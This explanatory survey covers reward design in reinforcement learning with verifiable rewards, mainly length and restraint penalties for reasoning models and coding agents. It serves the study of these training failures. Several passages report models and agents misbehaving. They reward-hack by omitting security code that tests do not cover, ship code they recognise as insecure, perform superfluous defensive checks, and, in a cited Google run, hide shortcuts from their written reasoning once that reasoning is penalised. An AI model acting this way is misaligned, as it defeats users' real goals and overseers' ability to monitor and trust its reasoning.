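# Rewarding the absence of needless actions in verifier-based reinforcement learning

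## What a verifier checks and what it ignores

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score at first came mostly from a second model that imitated human ratings. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly replaced that second model with a plain automatic check, called a verifier. A verifier may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, run a program against unit tests (short programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one), or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. Training against a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of open models and training recipes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit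 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular and write that it now underpins most open reasoning models.

Verifiers make mistakes. Rule-based answer checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected notation, and unit tests often accept incorrect programs. But even a verifier that judges the result correctly can ignore how the model got there, including how many steps it wasted, how much it padded the text, and whether it fixed a one-line bug with sixty lines. A needless action is a step, edit, call or passage that someone could remove without making the result worse for the user's real goal. Designers have tried to discourage needless actions with restraint rewards, which are reward terms that favour doing, writing or changing less. The arithmetic of the training explains why these rewards are necessary and why they go wrong so easily.

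### From a group of answers to an update

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure for an early version of their model. For each question the model writes 16 outputs. A rule gives each output a reward for a correct final answer, and another for keeping to a fixed format. The training algorithm then compares every output with its group:

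advantage = (reward of this output − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

This number is the group-relative advantage. An update to the model's parameters makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The process then repeats with new questions.

If five of the eight outputs in a group are correct, the average reward, ignoring the format reward, is 5/8, or 0.625. Each correct output is 0.375 above the average and each wrong one is 0.625 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation (0.484) gives advantages of +0.77 and −1.29. If one correct output reaches the answer in 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and another takes 3,000 because it restates the problem, solves it twice by different routes and checks the sum four times, both get +0.77. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026)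 uses an unscaled version, in which every correct output in a group of k with c correct has the advantage 1 − c/k, regardless of its length or the steps it contains. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is most likely on easy questions, where padding is least excusable.

The loss function can introduce a length bias that is not in the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the original algorithm divides each output's contribution to the loss by its length, which favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. This bias is an unintended effect of the normalisation, and some later variants drop the division.

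*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly how a verifier ignores needless actions by coding agents, which are language models that run commands in a code repository. It defines a silent fork as a turn at which the possible next actions differ in whether the task requires them but all lead to the same outcome. For example, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit its work or run the test again, and it will succeed either way. The paper proves that such a turn contributes exactly zero to the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. Consistent with this, across a small model's training runs, attempts with superfluous tests or checks passed 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. Where the instructions did not state how much to check, the superfluous work made successful attempts take 50% longer.

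### Why indifference turns into excess

If extra actions had no effect on the reward, training would leave them at whatever level the model started with, but many of them slightly raise the chance of passing. Suppose an additional check raises that chance from 0.90 to 0.91. The expected reward rises by 0.01 and nothing is deducted for the check, so training favours it. It also favours the next check, which adds only 0.001, and so on until further checks stop helping at all.

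Studies of rechecking suggest that these gains are small. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that most rechecks in a model's reasoning confirm what it already had. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that usually fewer than 2% of reflections turn a wrong answer into a right one, and that models reflect more on easier problems. A recheck that helps once in fifty times is probably not worth the wait for a user. But if the verifier doesn't penalize rechecking, the habit still raises the expected reward, provided that rechecks correct wrong answers more often than they spoil right ones.

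Yue, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, blame the all-or-nothing reward for what they describe as a preference for redundancy over the risk of error. They had DeepSeek-R1 examine 500 answers from each of two small reasoning models, and it found ineffective steps in 279 of one model's answers and 312 of the other's. These counts are rough because the judge was itself a model and missed some steps that human annotators had marked. In Guo and colleagues' training run, however, outputs grew steadily longer while accuracy on a competition mathematics test climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%, so much of the extra reasoning was presumably useful. Guo and colleagues concede that the finished model still overthinks simple questions.

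*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports a counterexample, in which a large open-weight model trained on 1,700 programming tasks with a reward based only on tests and no penalty for steps. The median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on one outside benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another, while pass rates rose on both. The most likely explanation is that a weak agent takes many steps that lead away from a solution. These lower the chance of passing, so the correctness reward is enough to remove them. It doesn't remove unneeded steps that are harmless or slightly useful. The incentive therefore still tends to produce the drift, but a large enough gain in competence can hide or outweigh it.

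### A price on each action

The obvious remedy is to charge for the work:

reward = correctness − price × cost

Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the verifier, minus a penalty λ for each unit used, where the units may be tokens, tool calls or changed lines. Let p be the chance of passing without some action, g the amount by which the action raises it, C the number of units already used, and c the number the action adds. The expected reward is p − λC without the action and p + g − λ(C + c) with it. The action therefore survives only if the gain in the chance of passing, g, exceeds the added penalty, λc.

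In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) apply this form to a small add-on that decides after each paragraph of reasoning whether to stop. They interpret the penalty per token as the increase in confidence needed to justify generating one more token, and they trained versions with penalties from 0.0001 down to 0.000001, as well as with no penalty. Suppose a recheck of 1,000 tokens raises the chance of passing from 0.90 to 0.91, a gain of 0.01. At the highest penalty, the recheck loses 0.1 and is dropped. At the lowest nonzero penalty, it loses only 0.001 and is kept. It breaks even at a penalty of 0.00001. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that acquire tools one at a time, which is that an agent should continue if the value gained per unit of resources used is at least the penalty rate.

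Applied one step at a time, the rule undervalues steps that only help later. Opening a file, for example, gains nothing until the edit that follows. Ehab and colleagues therefore compare the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and choosing well from then on. Yue and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to measure g directly. They cut the reasoning between steps, had the model answer several times from each cut, and rewarded each step by the change in average accuracy. Most steps showed no change, because a correct conclusion tends to need several of them. So they look a few steps ahead and give earlier steps a discounted share of a later change.

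### Needless for the verifier, needless for the user

In all of this, g is a gain in the chance that the verifier accepts. The user may care about something else.

Excess differs from errors of commission, in which the model does something wrong, such as deleting a function that other code calls. A verifier can catch these errors if somebody wrote a test for them. Mehta and colleagues' reward drops to zero if any test of previously working behaviour fails, so a patch that meets all 12 new requirements but breaks one old test out of 100 gets no reward. Excess leaves the result correct. It may be redundant, like rerunning a test on unchanged code, bloated, like a long patch for a short problem, or overcautious, as when the model refuses, hedges, asks or abstains where acting would have been right. Verifiers treat overcaution inconsistently, since hedging around an accepted answer doesn't lower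 the score, while abstaining usually scores zero, the same as a mistake.

Human reviewers do notice some of this. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human patches. One ground for rejection was "code quality", which covers verbose code, poor style and departures from a project's standards. Other patches did not work. Bloat alone must account for well under half of the rejections.

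The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. A precaution that no test covers doesn't raise the chance of passing, so a penalty on needless actions treats it as waste. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 programming tasks from real features that a programmer had first written insecurely and later repaired. They kept a task only if the insecure version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The reference solutions average 175 lines, of which the security repair accounts for about 30. A penalty per line, combined with functional tests, would reward a model for leaving out those 30 lines. Agents already leave such lines out without any penalty. The best setup that Zhao and colleagues tested produced working solutions for 57% of the tasks but secure ones for only 11.8%. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports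 that in 90 of 434 relevant runs (20.7%), the agent recognised a security risk and shipped the insecure code anyway. Adding security tests helps, but *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) warns that a push for security can strip out logic that the task requires.

A model that drops a safety check to save lines is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a formal definition in which a reward is hackable if one policy (roughly, one state of the model) can score higher on it than another while doing worse on the true goal. The paper proves that the full record of training, with every prompt, output and verdict, cannot be used to identify which accepted answers are wrong, because the same verdicts are compatible with different facts about which answers are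 correct. The theorem concerns wrong answers, but the reasoning seems to carry over to precautions, since the test results would be the same whether or not the user needs the safety check. Information about which precautions matter therefore has to come from somewhere other than the verifier.

Luo and colleagues use the task's instructions to decide which actions are needless. In their scheme, a good run passes, performs every check the task requires, and performs no defensive action the task does not require. They note that a reward for the least work that still passes would also count required checks as excess. Four frontier models overstepped in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs when the instructions stated how much to check, and behaved disproportionately in 64.0% to 97.9% when the instructions did not. The second range deserves some suspicion, because many careful programmers would run the whole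 test suite if nobody had told them what to run, and whether that is needless depends a good deal on who writes the rules.

### What to count, against what, and when

Every restraint reward must specify what it counts, what baseline it measures against, and when it applies. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show this for penalties on reasoning length in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, where they write the reward as a correctness term plus a length term multiplied by a control variable. The same choices arise for an agent acting in the world, where the baseline could be the starting state or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

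The gate determines which outputs receive the penalty. Without one, the null action (an empty answer or patch) can earn more than an honest attempt. Suppose an attempt at a hard problem has a 5% chance of passing and receives a penalty of 0.1. Its expected reward is −0.05, while an empty output gets 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes the common gated form, in which a correct output earns 1 minus the penalty and a wrong one earns 0. The same attempt then has an expected reward of 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, which is better than the empty output's 0. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ungated penalties fail in practice. With a simple additive penalty, rapid shortening dominated training at every penalty strength and performance collapsed, while multiplying the task reward by the length term avoided the collapse.

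A gate also changes when an extra action is worth taking. If penalties are small, the action is now worth taking if g exceeds roughly p times its penalty. Extra effort is therefore barely penalized on problems the model seldom solves and penalized almost in full on those it nearly always solves, which is about what a user would want. However, the gate relies on the verifier being accurate. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a language model as judge in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that the judge accepted.

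| Design | What it counts | Baseline | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehab and colleagues | Tokens of reasoning | Zero | None |
| Liu and colleagues, basic version | Tokens | A fixed target length | Correct outputs only |
| Peng and colleagues, own method | Tokens | Average length of the correct outputs to the same prompt | Correct outputs only, and weaker where few are correct |
| Luo and colleagues, whole-run penalty | Defensive actions and skipped checks | What the task requires | Passing runs only |

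Peng and colleagues show that when the common gated form is used in group-relative training, wrong outputs lower the group's average, so a correct output is compared with a length that is too short. If two outputs in eight are correct and average 4,000 tokens, they are effectively compared with 1,000 tokens, because the six wrong outputs count as zero.

A strict condition can also leave too little difference in reward between runs for training to learn from. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues rewarded only runs that passed, skipped no required check and contained no superfluous one. If an agent behaves well at each of eight silent forks with probability 0.7, fewer than 6% of its runs are clean, and about six in ten groups of eight runs contain no clean run at all. In the actual training, where the instructions left the amount of checking open, all runs received the same reward in 71% of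 groups, and twelve rounds did not reduce superfluous work. Single good actions were much easier to find than whole good runs. Twelve new actions sampled at the point where a run first went wrong included an acceptable one in 264 of 317 cases. Training on pairs of actions taken from the same point reduced the rate of disproportionate runs from 70.3% to 58.9%.

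## Penalties on the length of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, which costs users money and makes them wait. A trainer can count tokens without a judge or extra software, which is probably why so many restraint rewards target length. But the count is a crude measure, because it treats tokens in the fourth check of a sum the same as tokens in the step that solves the problem.

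Reasoning gets long partly because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), divides each output's contribution to the loss by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token is weighted by −0.001 in an answer of 1,000 tokens but by only −0.0001 in one of 10,000, so wrong answers tend to grow. A corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, which removes this incentive to write more on failed problems. Designers add a penalty on length because the correction doesn't encourage the model to write less on problems it solves.

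### From a flat rate to a difficulty gate

The simplest design charges every correct answer a flat rate per token, γ:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong

With a penalty of γ = 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.7. The penalty is gated, meaning that a wrong answer receives 0 at any length. But the same rate has to apply to every problem, and a correct answer of 10,000 tokens also receives 0.

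The designers of Kimi k1.5 (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead compared each answer with the others for the same prompt. In the formula that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives for it, the trainer adds a weighted length term to the correctness reward:

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

The shortest correct answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5, before weighting. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short but loses reward if it is long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that training collapsed with this reward, and attributes the collapse to the missing gate. This explanation is plausible because, when every answer in a group is wrong, the formula penalises only the longer ones, so the update favours giving up early on problems that the model cannot yet solve.

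Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, restricted the penalty to correct answers and limited its size:

reward = 1 − λ × s((length − average) ÷ standard deviation) if correct, 0 if wrong

Here s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ is the largest possible penalty. If λ is below 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however long the correct answer is. Dividing by the standard deviation is the method's weak point. On an easy prompt, the model's answers are all about the same length. If their standard deviation is 20 tokens, an answer 20 tokens above the average gets the same penalty as an answer 2,000 tokens above the average on a prompt where the standard deviation is 2,000.

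Penalizing length can severely reduce accuracy. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a small model was trained with a length penalty for 800 steps. At the stronger of two settings, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy was unaffected on the much harder AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

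The paper's own design divides by the average length instead, which does not shrink towards zero as the model grows confident:

reward = correctness ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average)

With α at 0.33, a correct answer of average length keeps about three quarters of its reward. MATH500 accuracy was 88.7% with 2,405 tokens per answer, compared with 5,788 tokens after ordinary training. The paper presents multiplying the reward as its main advance over adding a penalty, but it also shows that multiplying is identical to adding a gated penalty when the reward is pass-or-fail. Its advantage over Arora and Zanette's design must therefore come from using a different standard to judge length and a better-chosen penalty strength.

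Other designs set a target. In L1, which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, the model receives a requested length and loses reward in proportion to how far it lands from that length in either direction:

length term = −|length − target|

This gives the user control, but a target that suits most problems can be far too short for hard ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an L1 model of 7 billion parameters with the model it started from. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.9%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 43.5% as average length fell from 10,579 tokens to 4,026. A variant that penalizes only answers longer than the target did little better on AIME 2024, at 44.6%.

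Difficulty-aware gates try to avoid this by weakening the penalty on prompts that the model rarely solves. It is hard to say how common they are at the leading laboratories, because even developers who release their models' weights often keep the training recipe to themselves, as Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, point out. Their own employer, the software company ServiceNow, did document its recipe. It charges nothing until an answer comes within B tokens of the maximum length L, and then charges on a rising scale:

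penalty = (length − (L − B)) ÷ B

A wrong answer receives the full penalty, as does any answer that hits the limit without finishing. For a correct answer, the penalty is multiplied by the group's pass rate, so one that runs almost to the limit loses about 0.25 if a quarter of the group is correct and nearly 1 if the whole group is.

Pardinas and colleagues trained the same 15-billion-parameter model with and without the gate. On AIME 2025, the model trained with the fixed penalty scored 71.7% with about 11,100 tokens per answer, slightly below the 73.3% it scored before training. The model trained with the gated penalty scored 78.3% with 11,300 tokens. Most of the benefit seems to come from hard problems, since accuracy on the hardest group rose from 10% to 22%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems and the gated model's score had a standard deviation of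 2.8 points between sampling runs. The gated model also wrote shorter correct answers on the easier problems, which must be an indirect effect of training because its penalty is never heavier than the fixed one.

Peng and colleagues found something similar with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method also multiplies the length penalty by the pass rate. When they removed the pass rate from the penalty, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH500 barely changed.

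### When training pushes correct answers down

Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the flat-rate penalty does damage, and their algebra is worth following because it leads to a more useful result than the one they draw from it. Let p be the share of the group that is correct, M the average length of the correct answers, and ℓ the length of one correct answer. Wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward of the group is p(1 − γM). Before any rescaling, the correct answer's advantage is its own reward minus that average:

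advantage = (1 − γℓ) − p(1 − γM)

Peng and colleagues rearrange this as

advantage = (1 − p) − γ(ℓ − pM)

and conclude that training compares the answer with pM, a length that the wrong answers have diluted. In the earlier example, with two correct answers in eight and an average of 4,000 tokens, pM is 1,000. The algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The same expression can also be written as

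advantage = (1 − p)(1 − γM) − γ(ℓ − M)

The second term now compares an answer's length with M, the true average length of the correct answers. For a correct answer of exactly that length, the term is zero, and the advantage cannot be negative as long as the answer's reward, 1 − γM, is positive. At γ = 0.0001, each of the two correct 4,000-token answers has a reward of 0.6 and an advantage of +0.45. If the six wrong answers had been correct and equally long, the advantage would have been 0, so the wrong answers raise the advantage of the correct ones. They do not affect how training ranks two correct answers, whose advantages always differ by γ times the difference in length.

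The penalty narrows the gap in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one, here from 1 to 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this narrowing when the correct answers are equally long, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same proportion.

An experiment by Peng and colleagues is also evidence against the dilution argument. They compared their method, which measures length only among correct answers, with a variant that includes wrong answers too. If dilution led to excessive penalties, the variant should have produced shorter answers, but it produced longer ones, at 3,973 tokens against 3,248 on MATH500 and 11,111 against 9,616 on AIME 2025. They explain this by saying that wrong answers weaken the pressure to be brief, which is the opposite of what they infer from the derivation.

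The algebra does reveal a different problem. Whenever wrong answers earn 0, a correct answer has a negative advantage exactly when

its reward ÷ average reward of the correct answers < pass rate

A correct answer that earns the average reward for correct answers has a ratio of 1. The pass rate can't exceed 1, so training never makes that answer less likely. A longer correct answer has a ratio below 1, and training makes it less likely once the pass rate exceeds that ratio. For example, suppose the flat rate deducts 0.1 from the average correct answer's reward, leaving 0.9. A correct answer twice as long earns 0.8, a ratio of 0.89, so training makes it less likely whenever more than 89% of the group is correct.

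Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, reached the same condition from a different reward. Vollmer, who built a pair of language models alone, gave a correct answer 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 1 − λ if it was longer. If a share q of the correct answers counts as short, the long ones have a negative advantage when

pass rate > (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − λ(1 − q))

The numerator is the reward of a long correct answer and the denominator is the average reward of all correct answers, so this is a special case of the inequality above. When λ = 0.5 and half the correct answers are short, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds. For a group of 16 answers, the advantages are as follows.

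| Correct answers | Group average | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.5625 | +0.4375 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

With eight correct, training still encourages a long correct answer. With 12 correct, it discourages the same answer slightly.

A smaller penalty does not solve this. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proves that when nearly all answers in a group are correct, at least one of them must have a zero or negative advantage at any penalty strength, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any reduction in the penalty when every answer is correct. Length is then the only source of variation, so a penalty a tenth as large produces a tenth of the spread and, after the division, the same advantages.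 The paper therefore discards such groups. For the rest, it chooses the strongest penalty at which an answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage.

A difficulty gate helps only a little, because it relaxes the penalty on hard prompts, while the advantage of a long correct answer turns negative on easy ones. If we multiplied Vollmer's penalty of 0.5 by the pass rate, a long correct answer in the group with 12 correct would earn 0.625 against an average of 0.609, so its advantage would stay slightly positive. The pass rate above which long correct answers earn less than the average would rise from 67% to about 76%.

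### The Metis-1.6 run

A length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage, which makes that answer less likely. This is the intended effect if the long answers are padded versions of the short ones. But the extra length may come from a more careful method that other problems need, and the penalty would then discourage that method.

Vollmer believes this happened in the training of Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model. After an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 35.86% on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vollmer then trained it on mathematics and science problems with the median-based length reward. By step 40 the score had risen to 43.94%, with a median of 1,122 tokens per answer. By step 78 it had fallen to 34.34%, with a median of 676 tokens. The model's score on HMMT February 2026, a mathematics competition, also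 rose and then fell, from 12.12% at the start to 42.42% at step 50 and 24.24% at step 78.

According to Vollmer, the model's own improvement caused the reversal. As it solved more problems, more groups passed the two-thirds threshold, and training began to suppress valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The timing is consistent with this, but there was only one run and no comparison run. The drop on GPQA Diamond is 19 questions. Vollmer argues that short reasoning alone cannot be the cause, since the model did well with short answers at step 40. But before any reinforcement learning, the model had scored 52.02% with a median of 13,857 tokens, so answers had probably become too short for some questions well before the sign changed.

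The proposed fix takes one line of code. For every correct answer, the trainer replaces a negative advantage with zero:

advantage = max(0, advantage)

With this clamp, training still reinforces short correct answers and discourages wrong ones, but it neither reinforces nor discourages long correct ones. Vollmer did not repeat the unclamped run with the clamp. Three other training runs, on code, knowledge and tool use, used the clamp but lasted 2, 18 and 20 steps. The unclamped run was still improving at step 40, so they were too short to show whether the clamp prevents a later decline.

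The clamp may also have less effect than expected. In the group with 12 correct answers, it changes the long answers' advantage from −0.0625 to 0 and leaves the short answers at +0.4375. Making the short answers more likely still makes the long ones less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. The preference for short answers comes from the reward, which the clamp doesn't change. Suppose a quick method is right 85% of the time and receives a reward of 1 when it is right, while a careful method is right 99% of the time and receives 0.5. The quick method has an expected reward of 0.85 and the careful one 0.495, and only a smaller penalty would change that order.

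### Guessing, padding and brevity that spreads

The cheapest way to shorten reasoning is to stop reasoning and guess. The RecGPT-Mobile Team (2026), in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, describe this in a system that predicts what a shopper will search for next from recent clicks and purchases. They note that a short output may mean that the case was obvious or that the model named a popular product without looking at the evidence, and that a flat length penalty rewards both. An exact target creates the opposite temptation, since the model can fill the remaining space with repetition. Their solution is to charge only for length above a budget:

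reward = quality × exp(−λ × excess), where excess = max(0, length − budget) ÷ budget

The full version sets the budget from the shorter acceptable outputs for the same input. Outputs further below the budget get no extra reward, and the penalty applies only to outputs that pass a quality threshold. The quality score combines agreement with the shopper's actual search, support in the shopper's behaviour and the verdict of a second model. The team trained the same starting model with several rewards.

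| Reward | Quality | Median reasoning tokens | Outputs with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 52 | 92.0% |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 62 | 97.0% |
| Flat penalty, no gate | 64.8% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Quality gate, fixed budget | 74.0% | 42 | 97.4% |
| Quality gate, budget per input | 75.2% | 24 | 97.0% |
| Full version | 78.6% | 14 | 98.5% |

In the ungated run, quality at first reached 72.8% while the median reasoning length fell to six tokens. Then written reasoning almost disappeared and quality fell below its starting level. A judge that scored mainly fluency would have missed this failure, because the final outputs still read well. They scored higher for expression than those of the quality-only model (0.806 against 0.764) but far lower for being grounded in the shopper's behaviour (0.388 against 0.762).

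At one point in that run, the model replaced its reasoning with a single token. The RecGPT-Mobile team tested whether this token was a compressed thought. Deleting it lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with a token shuffled in from elsewhere made almost no difference. The token apparently only marked where the answer begins.

The gate accounts for most of the recovery, and the later refinements account for most of the token savings. The absolute quality figures may be inflated, because the same evaluator supplied the training reward and the final scores, and a model can learn to score well with a particular evaluator without producing better answers.

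Training a model to be brief on tasks where brevity is harmless can also make it brief on tasks where brevity lowers accuracy. In the stage before the run described above, Vollmer rewarded short answers and repeatedly lowered the maximum length. About three quarters of the prompts asked for correct formatting or tool calls, a quarter were mathematics problems and none were science questions. By step 198, accuracy on a test of following instructions had risen from 71.07% to 84.48%. Scores had fallen from 52.02% to 43.43% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, with answers about a fifth as long, and from 60% to 40% on AIME, a mathematics test, with answers about a sixth as long. Vollmer blames the lack of science problems and plans a more balanced mixture for the next model. But the mixture did include mathematics, where scores fell further than in science, so the balance of subjects is unlikely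 to be the whole explanation.

The effect of a length penalty also spreads from hard problems to easy ones. Peng and colleagues trained with a flat-rate penalty on 2,470 competition problems, then tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The average answer shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The same training without the penalty raised accuracy to 85.1%, so the penalty itself lowered accuracy by nine points. The corresponding loss on AIME 2025 was under two points, from 25.0% to 23.3%. With a second model, GSM8K answers fell to 224 tokens and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%.

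These results contradict the paper's prediction that a fixed penalty would be too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. They fit better with the inequality, under which pressure against long correct answers is greatest on prompts the model nearly always solves. Checking only the hardest benchmark for damage could therefore miss most of it.

Without a length penalty, reasoning usually grows too long during training, but it can also collapse. Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta trained models to decide whether posts and accounts violated a policy (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, 2025). The reward checked the final true-or-false label. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no meaningful content. Presumably the written reasoning did little to raise the chance of a correct label,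 so the reward did not sustain it.

Liu and colleagues responded with a reward for keeping the reasoning within a desired range of lengths. This raised one model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.54, but left another's at 0.49. When only length is rewarded, a model can meet the minimum with filler. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, scored against a rubric, brought the two models to 0.60 and 0.61. The confidence intervals are wide, but the quality reward produced the larger and more consistent gain.

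### Charging for steps instead of tokens

A length penalty treats all tokens alike, but a designer can try to penalize only the wasted ones. Li and colleagues divide the reasoning into blocks of roughly equal size and measure how much each block raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Estimating a block's value this way takes little compute because it does not require generating new answers from every intermediate point. Most blocks raise the log-probability by almost nothing, and only 4% raise it by more than 0.5.

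The trainer then calculates one penalty for the whole answer, with the median length of the group's correct answers as the target:

total penalty = λ × (length − target) ÷ target

Answers shorter than the target length receive no penalty. For longer ones, the trainer divides the penalty among the blocks in proportion to exp(−gain ÷ τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. If τ is 1 and an answer has two blocks with gains of 1 and 0, the useful block receives 27% of the penalty and the useless one 73%. A block also receives a reward if it raises the probability of the correct answer above its previous maximum. Both the penalty and the reward apply only to correct answers.

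Across six benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 56% fewer tokens than before, and its average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model used half as many tokens as before, and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. All the training problems were mathematical, but the models also used fewer tokens on science and programming tests. Because the comparison is with the models before training, part of the gain in accuracy may come from reinforcement learning in general. Still, accuracy rose while answers got shorter, which did not happen with the flat-rate penalty on GSM8K.

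*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It finds the first sentence in which the model states its final answer and penalizes only the text after it. This text made up 39.8% of a small model's reasoning when the answer was correct and 42.5% when it was wrong. On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.8% of cases, so the checking that followed seldom changed the answer. It could even do harm, since 23.2% of the responses that ran out of space before the model had finished thinking already contained the correct result.

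Penalizing the tail shortened the small model's output by 52.8% while its accuracy improved by 16.3%. A larger model's output shrank by 56.7% while its accuracy improved by 11.5%. Some of the improvement in accuracy probably comes from answers that now finish within the token limit.

Both methods depend on recognising waste correctly, and each can fail in a different way. Li and colleagues' measure gives no value to a check that finds no error, because the check leaves the probability of the answer unchanged. This is fair for the fifth check of a simple sum but harsh for the only check of a long proof. Chang and colleagues' rule does not penalise any checking before the first full answer, so a model could avoid the penalty by doing the same redundant checks before it answers. One version of their detector also treats the tail as empty if it cannot match any sentence to the final answer, which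 would reward a model for stating its intermediate result in an unusual form.

### What shortened reasoning still reveals

People also read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer, and shorter text is not always easier to follow. Researchers seldom measure this directly. Pardinas and colleagues came closest, using another language model to divide the reasoning on AIME 2025 into steps, before and after training. The number of steps stayed about the same, but correct answers used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step. The trained model also produced fewer unproductive steps. This suggests that it expressed the same kind of reasoning more tersely. It does not establish that a person could still follow each step, and compression can go as far as the single garbled line on the rotated complex number.

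Common measures of quality can be misleading here. In the content moderation study, the rate of factual errors in the explanations appeared to fall during training, but the reasoning was no better grounded in the policy than before. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the explanations getting shorter, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a more worrying result from a penalty for taking shortcuts rather than for length. In one training run, the penalty also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, and Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a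 model writes there.

Length penalties do not target shortcuts or any other subject, so Google's result does not directly apply to them. The incentive is similar in one respect, because a sentence that admits to a shortcut adds tokens without helping the answer pass the verifier. A flat-rate penalty penalizes that sentence like any other. A step-level penalty may penalize it more, because the admission leaves the probability of the correct answer unchanged and so appears unnecessary.

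## Written answers graded by checklist

A request for medical advice has no answer key, so trainers often turn it into a checklist, or rubric, and reward the model for the share of criteria its answer meets. This encourages surplus text, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the prompt and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, which stays fixed during training. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against each criterion, and the reward is the fraction met. Suppose the instructions are to mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and write exactly three bullet points. An answer that meets two of these earns 2/3. An all-or-nothing check would give it 0, the same as an answer that meets none. With checklist rewards, scores on an instruction-following test rose by up to 11.1 points.

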